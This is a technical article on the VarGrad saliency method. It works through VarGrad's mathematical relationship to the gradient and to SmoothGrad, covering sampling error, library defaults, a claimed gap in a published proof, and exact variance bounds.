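# VarGrad: what the variance of a classifier's gradients under input noise measures

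## How a variance-based saliency map is computed

VarGrad is a saliency method for neural network classifiers. A saliency method takes a single input, usually an image, and gives each pixel a score meant to reflect how much that pixel matters to the network's output. VarGrad makes many copies of the image with random noise added, computes the gradient of the output for each copy, and scores each pixel by the variance of its gradients. Researchers disagree about what this variance measures. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that it is independent of the gradient, yet Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that VarGrad was among the few methods that beat a random choice of pixels.

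The saliency method is distinct from two others with the same or a similar name. *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) introduces an estimator for variational inference, the fitting of approximate probability distributions. *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) ranks whole images by difficulty, using gradients from successive training checkpoints and no input noise.

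### The gradient map and why it looks noisy

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and produces one raw number per class, the logit $z_c$. A final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The class score $S_c$ is the output being explained, either the logit or the softmax probability. The definitions in this section hold for both, but the maps differ because the gradient of a probability combines the gradients of all the logits and shrinks towards zero when one class's probability is close to 1. In the VarGrad literature, Seo and colleagues assume a squashing function such as the softmax, whereas Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, take the gradient of the logit.

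The gradient map is the set of partial derivatives of the class score, one per pixel, taken at the image itself:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Entry $i$ of the gradient map is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. (In a colour image, each pixel's three values count as separate inputs.) For a linear score such as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input. In a deep network the gradient varies from one input to the next. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S_c / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, describes that variation. Its row $i$ gives the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes as each pixel changes.

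Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, \text{input})$. Each unit is either off, with slope zero, or on, with slope one. While no unit switches, the logits are linear in the pixels, so their gradient stays constant. When a unit switches, the gradient can jump.

A gradient map displayed as an image tends to look like static. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show one for a photograph of a gazelle, with bright pixels scattered over the frame that at best roughly match the regions a person would pick out. They consider two explanations. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is accurate despite looking noisy. Or the derivatives might fluctuate sharply under changes to the image too small to see, so that their values at any single point mean little.

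Smilkov and colleagues favoured the second explanation. To illustrate it, they added one sample of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to an image and followed a straight line from the original to the noisy version. The two images looked identical to a person, and the model classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the partial derivatives at a single chosen pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image. This test covers only one pixel on one short path, and the paper calls the explanation a conjecture. The explanation is consistent with how ReLU units are expected to behave, since ordinary training does not push the derivatives to vary smoothly.

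Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. With enough copies, the average approaches the gradient blurred by a Gaussian kernel, which can't feasibly be computed directly because an image has so many inputs. They tested it mainly on Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and judged the maps by eye because there is no ground truth for saliency maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, although the ideal amount depended on the image.

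### From the mean to the variance

VarGrad follows the SmoothGrad procedure up to the last step:

1. Choose the class to explain, the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies $n$.
2. For copy $k$, draw a separate Gaussian value with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel, and add the resulting noise image $\delta^{(k)}$ to the original image $x$.
3. Run the network on the noisy copy and compute the gradient of the class score there, $g_i^{(k)} = g_i(x + \delta^{(k)})$.
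4. Once all $n$ copies are done, reduce the $n$ gradients at each pixel to a single number.

Three reductions are in use. SmoothGrad takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i^{(k)}$$

SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of the squares:

$$\mathrm{SQ}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(g_i^{(k)}\right)^2$$

VarGrad takes the variance:

$$\mathrm{VG}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(g_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{SG}_i\right)^2$$

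Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant of SmoothGrad that does not appear in the original paper but is the default in the open-source code.

Step 2 adds noise to every pixel at once, so a pixel's VarGrad score measures how much its gradient varies when the whole image is perturbed, not when that pixel alone changes. The network's weights stay fixed, so the score does not include variation from retraining. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that input gradients also vary considerably with a network's random starting weights.

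A short calculation ties the three aggregates together. Expanding the square in the variance gives

$$\mathrm{VG}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left(g_i^{(k)}\right)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SG}_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_i^{(k)} + \mathrm{SG}_i^2$$

The first term is $\mathrm{SQ}_i$. The sum in the middle term is again the mean, so that term equals $-2\,\mathrm{SG}_i^2$, and what remains is $\mathrm{VG}_i = \mathrm{SQ}_i - \mathrm{SG}_i^2$. Rearranged:

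$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \text{VarGrad} + (\text{SmoothGrad})^2$$

The identity holds exactly for any network and any number of noisy copies. It splits the mean squared gradient at each pixel into the square of the mean gradient and the variance around that mean. SmoothGrad keeps the mean and treats the variance as a nuisance, while VarGrad keeps only the variance.

In an invented example with five gradients at each of two pixels, the gradient at pixel A is large and steady, while the gradient at pixel B keeps changing sign.

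| | Five noisy gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 16.02 | 0.02 |
| Pixel B | 3, −2, 2, −3, 1 | 0.2 | 5.40 | 5.36 |

SmoothGrad ranks A far above B, and VarGrad ranks B far above A. In both rows, the SmoothGrad-Squared value equals the variance plus the squared mean (16.02 = 0.02 + 4.0² and 5.40 = 5.36 + 0.2²). SmoothGrad-Squared also ranks A above B here, but only because A's steady gradient is so large. If most pixels in an image behaved like B, with positive and negative values nearly cancelling, the squared mean would add almost nothing and SmoothGrad-Squared would give practically the same map as VarGrad.

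Brightening pixel A reliably raises the class score, but brightening pixel B might raise or lower it, depending on small disturbances elsewhere in the image. A reader who expects a saliency map to show what raises the score would rank A higher, while a reader looking for where the network's response is least stable would rank B higher. The definition of VarGrad does not establish which pixel is more important.

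### What follows from the definition

A variance is never negative, so a VarGrad map has no sign and can't show whether a pixel supports a class or counts against it. How much this matters depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues found signed gradients informative for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white on black. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggested this may be because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign, although both are balls.

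A VarGrad score has the units of a squared gradient. Doubling the class score quadruples every VarGrad score, and rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies the scores by 255², or 65,025, provided that the noise is rescaled too. Neither change affects the ranking of pixels within an image, but both make raw scores hard to compare across models. Squaring also exaggerates contrast, because a pixel whose gradient scatters ten times as widely as its neighbour's gets a hundred times the score. Seo and colleagues remark that VarGrad maps look particularly sparse beside those of other methods. Some of that sparseness may come from the squaring, and taking the square root of each score, which gives the standard deviation, would reduce it without changing the ranking.

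Steps 1 to 4 work with any method that assigns a number to each pixel, not just the plain gradient. The method whose noisy outputs VarGrad compares is called the base method. Besides the gradient, Hooker and colleagues used two other base methods, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop blocks negative gradients at ReLU units during the backward pass. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the input, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images.

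Small choices in the base method affect the result. If the base method returns the absolute value of the gradient, the values at pixel B become 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1, their mean rises from 0.2 to 2.2, and their variance falls from 5.36 to 0.56. SmoothGrad-Squared stays at 5.40 because squaring already removes the sign.

### Sampling error

Fresh noise gives a slightly different map each time, and standard statistics say how different. Suppose the gradients at a pixel follow a roughly normal distribution with true variance $v$. The sample variance (the sum of squared deviations divided by $n-1$), multiplied by $(n-1)/v$, then follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean $n-1$ and variance $2(n-1)$. Dividing its standard deviation by its mean gives the relative standard error of the estimate:

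$$\frac{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}{n-1} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

The error is 38% of the true value with 15 copies, 20% with 50, and 10% with 201.

These figures are probably optimistic. If the gradients at a pixel are usually moderate but occasionally extreme, as they might be where ReLU units switch, the estimated variance depends on a few rare draws. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the error is about 59% at 15 copies and 32% at 50.

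Errors of this size matter most when someone uses the map to rank pixels. If two pixels have true variances that differ by a factor of 1.5, and the gradients are normal and the errors independent, the map puts them in the wrong order about 23% of the time with 15 copies and about 8% with 50. With either number of copies, it almost always orders pixels correctly when their variances differ by a factor of ten, so the broad outline of a map stabilizes with far fewer copies than the fine ordering.

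Published advice on the number of noisy copies comes from work on the mean. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, but they were judging SmoothGrad maps by eye, which gives little evidence of how quickly a variance settles. Hooker and colleagues used 15 copies for all three aggregates and credited that number to the SmoothGrad paper. Each copy needs its own run of the base method, which is an obvious reason to keep the number low. Hooker and colleagues' version of Integrated Gradients already used 25 points along the path, so 15 noisy copies required 375 gradient computations per image.

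### What current software computes

Two current libraries follow the definitions above but differ in details that a user could easily miss. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, offers all three aggregates through a wrapper called NoiseTunnel, which accepts any of the library's attribution methods as the base. It keeps running sums of the outputs and of their squares, divides both by $n$, and subtracts the squared mean from the mean square to get VarGrad. Using the identity this way avoids storing every noisy map, but it makes the result sensitive to rounding. At a pixel like A, the program subtracts 16.00 from 16.02. When the two numbers are even closer, the rounding error can be larger than the difference or even make the result slightly negative.

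By default, NoiseTunnel uses five noisy copies and a noise level of 1.0. With five copies, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of 71%. On images scaled from 0 to 1, a noise level of 1.0 equals the entire range of pixel values and is five to ten times what Smilkov and colleagues recommended.

According to its documentation, the *VarGrad* method in Xplique, a library for Keras models, has more cautious defaults of 50 copies and a noise level of 0.2. The documentation recommends noise of about 20% of the input range and explaining the logit (the layer before the softmax). For images, Xplique also averages over the colour channels by default, whereas Captum returns one score per channel. Xplique divides by $n-1$ and Captum divides by $n$, which makes Xplique's scores 25% larger at five copies and 2% larger at 50. This factor is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change the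 ranking.

According to Xplique, one reason to use the method is that averaging has a smoothing effect, which reduces visual noise. That is the argument for SmoothGrad. VarGrad uses the average only to measure deviations from it, so the smoothed gradient itself is not part of the result.

### Where the method came from

VarGrad first appeared in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The four researchers, at Google Brain, tested whether existing saliency maps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. They were not proposing a new way to explain classifiers, and VarGrad was one of several methods they examined. They chose the methods for ease of implementation, running time and memory requirements.

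The paper introduces VarGrad as "a variance analog to SmoothGrad" and gives a one-line formula for the variance of any explanation map under Gaussian noise. It doesn't explain why the variance should indicate importance, or how to choose the noise level or the number of noisy copies. The acknowledgments thank Jaime Smith for the idea.

A few months later, Seo and colleagues noted that the original paper hardly discussed the principle behind the method. They called the relationship between the variability of noisy maps and the map of the clean image "highly unclear". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the longer paper in which Adebayo and colleagues included their workshop results, moved the definition of VarGrad to an appendix and added one sentence of theory, which cites the analysis by Seo and colleagues.

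## The case that the variance contains no gradient term

At a 2018 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Seo and colleagues argued that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, and Adebayo and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their appendix. The proof uses a long series of derivatives, but the core of the argument needs only the definition of variance.

### Why the gradient cancels

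Take one pixel $i$ and split its gradient at a noisy copy into the gradient at the original image and whatever the noise $\varepsilon$ has changed:

$$g_i(x + \varepsilon) = g_i(x) + r_i(\varepsilon)$$

The first part, $g_i(x)$, is the value of the gradient map at pixel $i$. It does not depend on the noise, so it is the same in every copy. Adding the same number to every item in a list shifts the mean but does not change the variance. VarGrad at pixel $i$ is therefore the variance of $r_i$, whether $g_i(x)$ is 0.01 or 1,000. This step holds for any network, any type of noise and any number of copies.

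To find out what $r_i$ contains, Seo and colleagues use a Taylor series, which writes a smooth function near a point in terms of its derivatives at that point:

$$g_i(x+\varepsilon) = g_i(x) + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k + \ldots$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is an entry of the Hessian at $x$, and $T_{ijk}$ is a third derivative of the class score, the rate at which $H_{ij}$ changes with pixel $k$. If the noise is small enough, the terms with a single $\varepsilon$ dominate, because a typical $\varepsilon_j$ has size $\sigma$ and a product of two has size $\sigma^2$.

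Keep only those terms. The noise values at different pixels are independent, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. The term $H_{ij}\varepsilon_j$ has variance $H_{ij}^2\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{VG}_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2$$

For small noise, VarGrad at pixel $i$ is the noise variance times the sum of squares of row $i$ of the Hessian. The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the pixel's own curvature, and every other entry is an interaction, meaning how the slope at pixel $i$ changes as another pixel changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so each row has 150,527 interactions. A pixel with no curvature of its own can still get a high score if enough other pixels alter its effect.

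### Linear functions are invisible

Adding a linear function $w_1x_1 + \ldots + w_dx_d$ to the class score adds $w_i$ to every noisy gradient at pixel $i$ and to their mean. The deviations from the mean don't change, so VarGrad stays the same for every image and noise level, but the gradient map shifts by $w$. Since $w$ can be any vector, two models can have identical VarGrad maps for every image while their gradient maps for a given image differ by any amount at each pixel.

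In the extreme case of a fully linear model, the gradient is the same at every input, so the VarGrad map is zero at every pixel, however large the weights are.

The gradient map doesn't determine VarGrad either. Adding $\frac{c}{2}(x_i - a_i)^2$ to the score, where $a$ is the image being examined, leaves the gradient at $a$ unchanged because the added term has zero slope there. But the addition raises $H_{ii}$ by $c$, which changes the VarGrad score of pixel $i$.

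A score with two inputs shows how far apart the two maps can be. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2$$

The gradient is $(10, x_2)$, which equals $(10, 1)$ at the point $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 1 + \varepsilon_2)$ at a noisy copy of it. The noise leaves the first entry unchanged and adds $\varepsilon_2$ to the second, so VarGrad is $(0, \sigma^2)$. This is exact because $f$ has no nonzero derivatives beyond the second. VarGrad therefore ranks $x_2$ first and assigns $x_1$ a value of zero, even though raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the score by 1 and raising $x_2$ by the same amount increases it by only 0.105.

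| Class score | Point | Gradient map | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_1 + x_2^2/2$ | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | (0, $\sigma^2$) |
| $1000x_1 + x_2^2/2$ | (1, 1) | (1000, 1) | (0, $\sigma^2$) |
| $10x_1 + 5x_2$ | any | (10, 5) | (0, 0) |
| $x_1x_2$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | ($\sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$) |

The last row is the reverse of the first. At the origin, the product $x_1x_2$ has zero slope with respect to both inputs, yet both get a positive score because the slope with respect to each input equals the other input, which varies under the noise.

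*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that assign credit to inputs, lists a common requirement for explanations called the sensitivity axiom: a feature that changes the prediction must get nonzero credit. VarGrad violates this axiom whenever a pixel changes the classifier's score at a constant rate, as $x_1$ does above. In a hypothetical animal classifier whose logit includes 50 times the brightness of a watermark pixel, the watermark could decide every classification and VarGrad would still give it no credit. The plain gradient also violates the axiom, but in a different case, when the score is flat around the image and would change further away.

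The examples fit logits better than probabilities. Adding a linear function to a probability would push it outside the range from 0 to 1 for some inputs. A linear classifier has a VarGrad map of zeros if the class score is the logit, but generally not if it is the softmax probability, because softmax is nonlinear. Seo and colleagues assume a squashed score, which excludes the clearest examples of their conclusion.

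In this argument, "independent" means that one can change the gradient at $x$ freely without changing VarGrad. The gradient and VarGrad maps can still be statistically related across the pixels of a real image. For example, if training produced networks in which the pixels with the largest gradients also had the most curvature, the maps would look alike even though the gradient cancels.

### Theorem 2 and what its authors drew from it

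Seo and colleagues state the result as Theorem 2 of their paper. It assumes that the class score has continuous derivatives up to order $l + 2$, for some even number $l$, on a ball that contains the image and all its noisy copies. (Most modern networks are not this smooth, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges.) It also assumes enough copies for sample averages to be close to their expected values. For a score with a single input, the theorem amounts to

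$$\mathrm{VG} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(\frac{g^{(k)}(x)}{k!}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon^k) + \text{remainder}$$

where $g^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative of the gradient and the remainder involves derivatives of order $l+1$. With many inputs the pattern is the same, except that products of noise values at different pixels take the place of $\varepsilon^k$. The sum starts at $k = 1$. A term for $k = 0$ would contain the gradient itself, and there is none. The $k = 1$ terms are the Hessian-row formula.

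According to a companion theorem, SmoothGrad does keep the gradient, along with higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues then compare seven methods by what their formulas contain. Two, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, pass the output back through the network layer by layer by fixed rules, and earlier work had shown that both can be written in terms of gradients.

| Method | Multiplies by the input | Gradient term | Higher derivatives |
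|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | yes | no |
| Gradient × Input | yes | yes | no |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | no |
| ε-LRP | yes | yes | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | no |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | yes |
| VarGrad | no | no | yes |

VarGrad is the only method in the table without a gradient term, but the table does not treat every method alike. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at points between a reference image and the input. Expanding each of those gradients around the input, as Seo and colleagues do for SmoothGrad, would produce higher derivatives for Integrated Gradients too. Whether a method counts as a higher-derivative method therefore depends partly on whether one chooses to expand it.

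Seo and colleagues regarded it as undeniable that noise-adding methods give qualitatively better maps than the plain gradient, yet by their analysis, higher derivatives distinguish these methods from it. To reconcile the two, they "cautiously propose" that higher derivatives may correlate with whatever a sensible set of axioms would define as a good explanation. They found little earlier work in this direction. The closest was Grad-CAM++, which uses higher derivatives to weight a network's internal feature maps.

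The support for this conjecture is weak. The maps look better to people, but that doesn't show that they are faithful to the model. VarGrad also differs from the plain gradient by squaring, not only in the derivatives it uses. The appeal to axioms is also an argument against VarGrad, since a method built only from higher derivatives fails the sensitivity axiom.

Seo and colleagues also did not test the theorem on a network. They say that computing the series directly is intractable because it requires listing every combination of pixels at every order and computing a derivative for each. For an image with 150,528 inputs, a single pixel has about 11 billion distinct third derivatives of the form $T_{ijk}$ and about 570 trillion distinct fourth derivatives.

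The leading term requires only the sum of squares of each Hessian row, which can be estimated without building the Hessian. The standard method is to draw a noise image $v$ with variance 1 at each pixel and compute the product $Hv$. Automatic differentiation can do this with roughly as much computation as a few gradients. The expected square of entry $i$ of $Hv$ is $\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, so averaging the squares over many draws estimates the whole map. On a network with smooth units, one could compare this estimate with VarGrad at smaller and smaller noise levels to see where they differ.

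### A gap in the proof

The series in Theorem 2, as printed, is wrong beyond the leading terms. The counterexample below is an original calculation, not a published result.

The proof, in Appendix D of the paper, sorts the Taylor series terms into odd orders ($\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^3$ and so on) and even orders. The covariance between an odd term and an even term is zero, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and its odd powers average to zero. Within each group, though, the proof adds the variances of the terms as if they were uncorrelated, when in fact they are correlated. When $\varepsilon$ is large and positive, so is $\varepsilon^3$. Their covariance is $3\sigma^4$, and their correlation is $3/\sqrt{15}$, or about 0.77.

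A score with one input is enough to show the effect. Let its gradient be

$$g(x) = ax + bx^3$$

and take $x = 0$, where the gradient is zero. The noisy gradient is $a\varepsilon + b\varepsilon^3$, which has mean zero, so its variance is the expected value of its square. Gaussian noise has $E[\varepsilon^2] = \sigma^2$, $E[\varepsilon^4] = 3\sigma^4$ and $E[\varepsilon^6] = 15\sigma^6$. Expanding the square gives the exact result:

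$$\mathrm{VG} = a^2\sigma^2 + 6ab\,\sigma^4 + 15b^2\sigma^6$$

For $l = 4$ the printed series gives $a^2\sigma^2 + 15b^2\sigma^6$, which omits the middle term of the exact variance, $6ab\sigma^4$. The remainder can't make up the difference, because it depends on the fifth derivative of $g$, which is zero for a cubic. With $a = 1$, $b = -0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the exact variance is $1 - 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.55$, while the series gives 1.15.

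The series can be too high or too low. If $b$ is $+0.1$, the exact value is 1.75, but the series still gives 1.15. For gradients of this form, the series is at most 4.4 times the true variance, when $b\sigma^2/a$ is about $-0.26$, and the true variance is at most 1.8 times the series, when $b\sigma^2/a$ is about $+0.26$. With little noise the two values nearly agree, differing by 0.6% at $\sigma = 0.1$ and $b = -0.1$.

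For a score with many inputs, the complete contribution at order $\sigma^4$ is

$$\sigma^4\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}^2 + \sum_j H_{ij}\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 H_{ij}}{\partial x_k^2}\right]$$

The printed series includes the first sum and omits the second. The omitted sum is negative when curvature is strong at the image and fades in the surrounding region. The Hessian at $x$ then overstates how much the gradient varies over the noise.

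The omitted covariances do not add a gradient term to the variance, because each is a product of derivatives of $g_i$ and none contains $g_i(x)$ itself. The leading term is also correct. If the expansion stops at $l = 2$, the terms listed in the theorem are uncorrelated, and the cubic part belongs to the remainder. The omission matters when using the later terms, for instance to estimate how large the noise can be before the Hessian-row formula becomes inaccurate.

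### An exact expansion

A correct series exists, and it is older than VarGrad. *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009), a work on the mathematics of disordered magnets, contains a formula for the variance of any smooth function of independent Gaussian variables. Applied to the gradient at pixel $i$, with the noise level written out, it becomes

$$\mathrm{VG}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\sigma^{2k}}{k!}\,\left\lVert E\left[\nabla^k g_i(x+\varepsilon)\right]\right\rVert^2$$

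The symbol $\nabla^k g_i$ is the collection of all $k$-th derivatives of the gradient at pixel $i$, and its squared norm is the sum of their squares. For $k = 1$ the collection is row $i$ of the Hessian. The formula averages each derivative over the noise before squaring it, whereas Theorem 2 uses the derivative at $x$ alone. This difference accounts for all the missing covariances.

The proof compares two noisy copies of the input. Let $u$ be the correlation between the noise in the two copies, and let $\psi(u)$ be the expected product of their gradients at pixel $i$. When $u = 0$, the copies are independent, so $\psi(0)$ is the square of the mean gradient. When $u = 1$, they are identical, so $\psi(1)$ is the mean of the squared gradient. The variance is therefore $\psi(1) - \psi(0)$. Differentiating $\psi$ with respect to $u$ replaces each gradient in the product with its first derivatives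 (times $\sigma$), a second differentiation brings in the second derivatives, and so on. Because the copies are independent at $u = 0$, the Taylor series for $\psi$ around that point has the squared averages of these derivatives as its coefficients. Setting $u = 1$ and subtracting $\psi(0)$ gives the formula.

The cubic example can serve as a check. With $x = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$:

- The first derivative of $g$ is $a + 3b\varepsilon^2$, which averages to $a + 3b = 0.7$. Its square contributes 0.49.
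- The second derivative is $6b\varepsilon$, which averages to zero and contributes nothing.
- The third derivative is $6b = -0.6$ everywhere. Its square, 0.36, divided by $3! = 6$, contributes 0.06.

The total is 0.55, the exact value. In symbols, the terms are $\sigma^2(a + 3b\sigma^2)^2$ and $6b^2\sigma^6$, and expanding the first gives the missing $6ab\sigma^4$.

The formula works because it writes the gradient in terms of Hermite polynomials of the noise. For $\sigma = 1$, the first three are $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^2 - 1$ and $\varepsilon^3 - 3\varepsilon$. They are uncorrelated with one another, so their separate variances can be added. The proof of Theorem 2 tried to do the same with plain powers of the noise, but powers such as $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^3$ are correlated. Since $\varepsilon^3$ equals the third Hermite polynomial plus three times the first, the cubic part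 of the gradient adds $3b$ to the linear coefficient, changing it from 1 to 0.7.

As stated in the 2009 work, the theorem requires bounded derivatives of every order, which a cubic doesn't have. It still holds for polynomials, because they are finite sums of Hermite polynomials and the series ends after a few terms. For other functions, a finite version is useful. *Talagrand inequality at second order and application to Boolean analysis* (Tanguy, 2018) presents a related formula that can be read as a Taylor expansion of the variance with a remainder.

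The exact expansion also shows how VarGrad relates to SmoothGrad, which is the average of the noisy gradients. Averaging a derivative over the noise gives the same result as differentiating the average. So, with enough noisy copies, $E[\nabla g_i(x + \varepsilon)]$ contains the rates at which the SmoothGrad score of pixel $i$ changes with each pixel of the image, and the first term of the series is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of squares of those rates. VarGrad therefore depends on how the SmoothGrad map changes as the image changes, but not on the map's value at $x$, which cancels just as the plain gradient does.

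### How large the variance can be

No term in the exact expansion is negative, so any one of them is a lower bound on VarGrad. The first gives

$$\mathrm{VG}_i \ge \sigma^2 \sum_j \left(E[H_{ij}(x+\varepsilon)]\right)^2$$

An upper bound comes from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a function by the average squared length of its gradient. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) contains a proof for continuously differentiable functions of independent standard Gaussian variables. Here the function is itself a gradient, so its own gradient is a row of the Hessian:

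$$\mathrm{VG}_i \le \sigma^2\, E\left[\sum_j H_{ij}(x+\varepsilon)^2\right]$$

The two bounds differ only in the order of averaging and squaring. The lower bound averages each Hessian entry over the noise and then squares it, so curvature that changes sign from one noisy copy to another cancels, while the upper bound squares first, so nothing cancels. Neither bound has a factor that grows with the number of inputs, which matters for images with 150,528 inputs.

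According to a proposition in *Normal Convergence Using Malliavin Calculus With Applications and Examples* (2017), the upper bound equals the variance only for a constant plus a linear function of the noise. The bound therefore equals VarGrad only if the gradient at pixel $i$ changes at a constant rate in every direction, as it does when the class score is quadratic. In the earlier example, $10x_1 + x_2^2/2$, the Hessian row of $x_2$ is $(0, 1)$ everywhere, and both bounds equal $\sigma^2$.

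*Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (2014) gives a tighter upper bound on the variance, the average of the two bounds above. All three bounds can be computed for the cubic gradient with $a = 1$, $b = -0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower bound (first term of the exact expansion) | 0.49 |
| Exact variance | 0.55 |
| Tighter upper bound | 0.58 |
| Poincaré upper bound | 0.67 |
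| Hessian-row formula at $x$ | 1.00 |
| Series as printed in Theorem 2, with $l = 4$ | 1.15 |

The last two values are above the Poincaré bound, so neither can be the variance of this gradient. The Hessian-row formula is only approximate at this noise level, and it approaches the true value as $\sigma$ shrinks. The printed series is less accurate here than its first term alone, because it adds the positive variance of the cubic part but omits the larger negative covariance.

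*Variance Bounds* (2024) gives another exact series, which provides a separate check. It starts from the Poincaré bound, then alternately subtracts and adds the averages of squared higher derivatives, each divided by a factorial. In the cubic example, the second and third derivatives both have a mean square of 0.36. Dividing by 2 and 6 gives 0.18 and 0.06, so the series sums to $0.67 - 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.55$.

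Under the smoothness that these results assume, VarGrad gives pixel $i$ a score of zero exactly when the pixel's effect on the class score is linear and doesn't depend on the other pixels. Row $i$ of the Hessian is then zero everywhere, so the upper bound is zero and so is VarGrad. Conversely, if VarGrad is zero and the gradient is continuous, the gradient at pixel $i$ must be the same number, $w_i$, at every input, because Gaussian noise can reach any of them. The class score is then $w_ix_i$ plus a function of the other pixels. Pixels that score zero therefore include those the model ignores, for which $w_i = 0$, and those with a constant nonzero gradient of any size.

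## The case that the variance still reflects the gradient

A VarGrad map can resemble the gradient map even though the gradient cancels out of the variance. Seo and colleagues nevertheless write that VarGrad is "not related to the saliency map", by which they mean the gradient map. Whether they are right depends on what "independent of the gradient" means. The phrase has at least three meanings:

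- The formula for the variance at $x$ has no term for the gradient at $x$.
- Adding a linear function to the class score changes the gradient and leaves VarGrad as it was.
- The two maps have no association in real networks, so a pixel with a large gradient is no more likely than any other to have a large variance.

The previous section proved that the variance has no gradient term and does not change when a linear function is added to the classifier. Neither result rules out an association between the variance and the gradient. Whether one exists depends on which networks training produces, so a theorem about derivatives cannot settle it.

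Seo and colleagues show VarGrad maps beside gradient maps for Inception v3, using 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.025, but they don't report a correlation between the two. A rank correlation across pixels, computed for many images, would be direct evidence of whether the variance reflects the gradient. In some simple models, this correlation is exactly 1.

### Scores that depend on one weighted sum

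Suppose the class score depends on the pixels only through a single weighted sum:

$$S_c(x) = \varphi(s), \qquad s = w_1x_1 + \ldots + w_dx_d$$

Logistic regression has this form, with a sigmoid curve for $\varphi$. The gradient at pixel $i$ is $w_i\varphi'(s)$. Noise changes the sum by $w \cdot \varepsilon$, which is one number for the whole image, so the noisy gradient at pixel $i$ is $w_i\varphi'(s + w \cdot \varepsilon)$ and its variance is

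$$\mathrm{VG}_i = w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\varphi'(s + w\cdot\varepsilon)\right]$$

The variance on the right is the same for every pixel. The squared gradient is $w_i^2\varphi'(s)^2$, which is also $w_i^2$ times a common factor. Wherever both maps are nonzero, VarGrad therefore ranks the pixels in the same order as the absolute gradient. This holds at any noise level, and it holds with as few as two noisy copies because sampling error changes only the common factor.

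The gradient at $x$ still cancels, but the remaining term, $w_i[\varphi'(s + w\cdot\varepsilon) - \varphi'(s)]$, contains the same weight $w_i$ that produced the gradient.

Adding a linear function $v \cdot x$ to the score changes the gradient but not VarGrad, so it can break the link between them. However, the new score usually depends on two weighted sums and no longer belongs to this family of models. The exception is when $v$ is a multiple of $w$. Every entry of the gradient is then multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking by absolute gradient stays the same unless that factor is zero. Changing the gradient while keeping VarGrad fixed can therefore mean comparing a model with others that its architecture can't represent.

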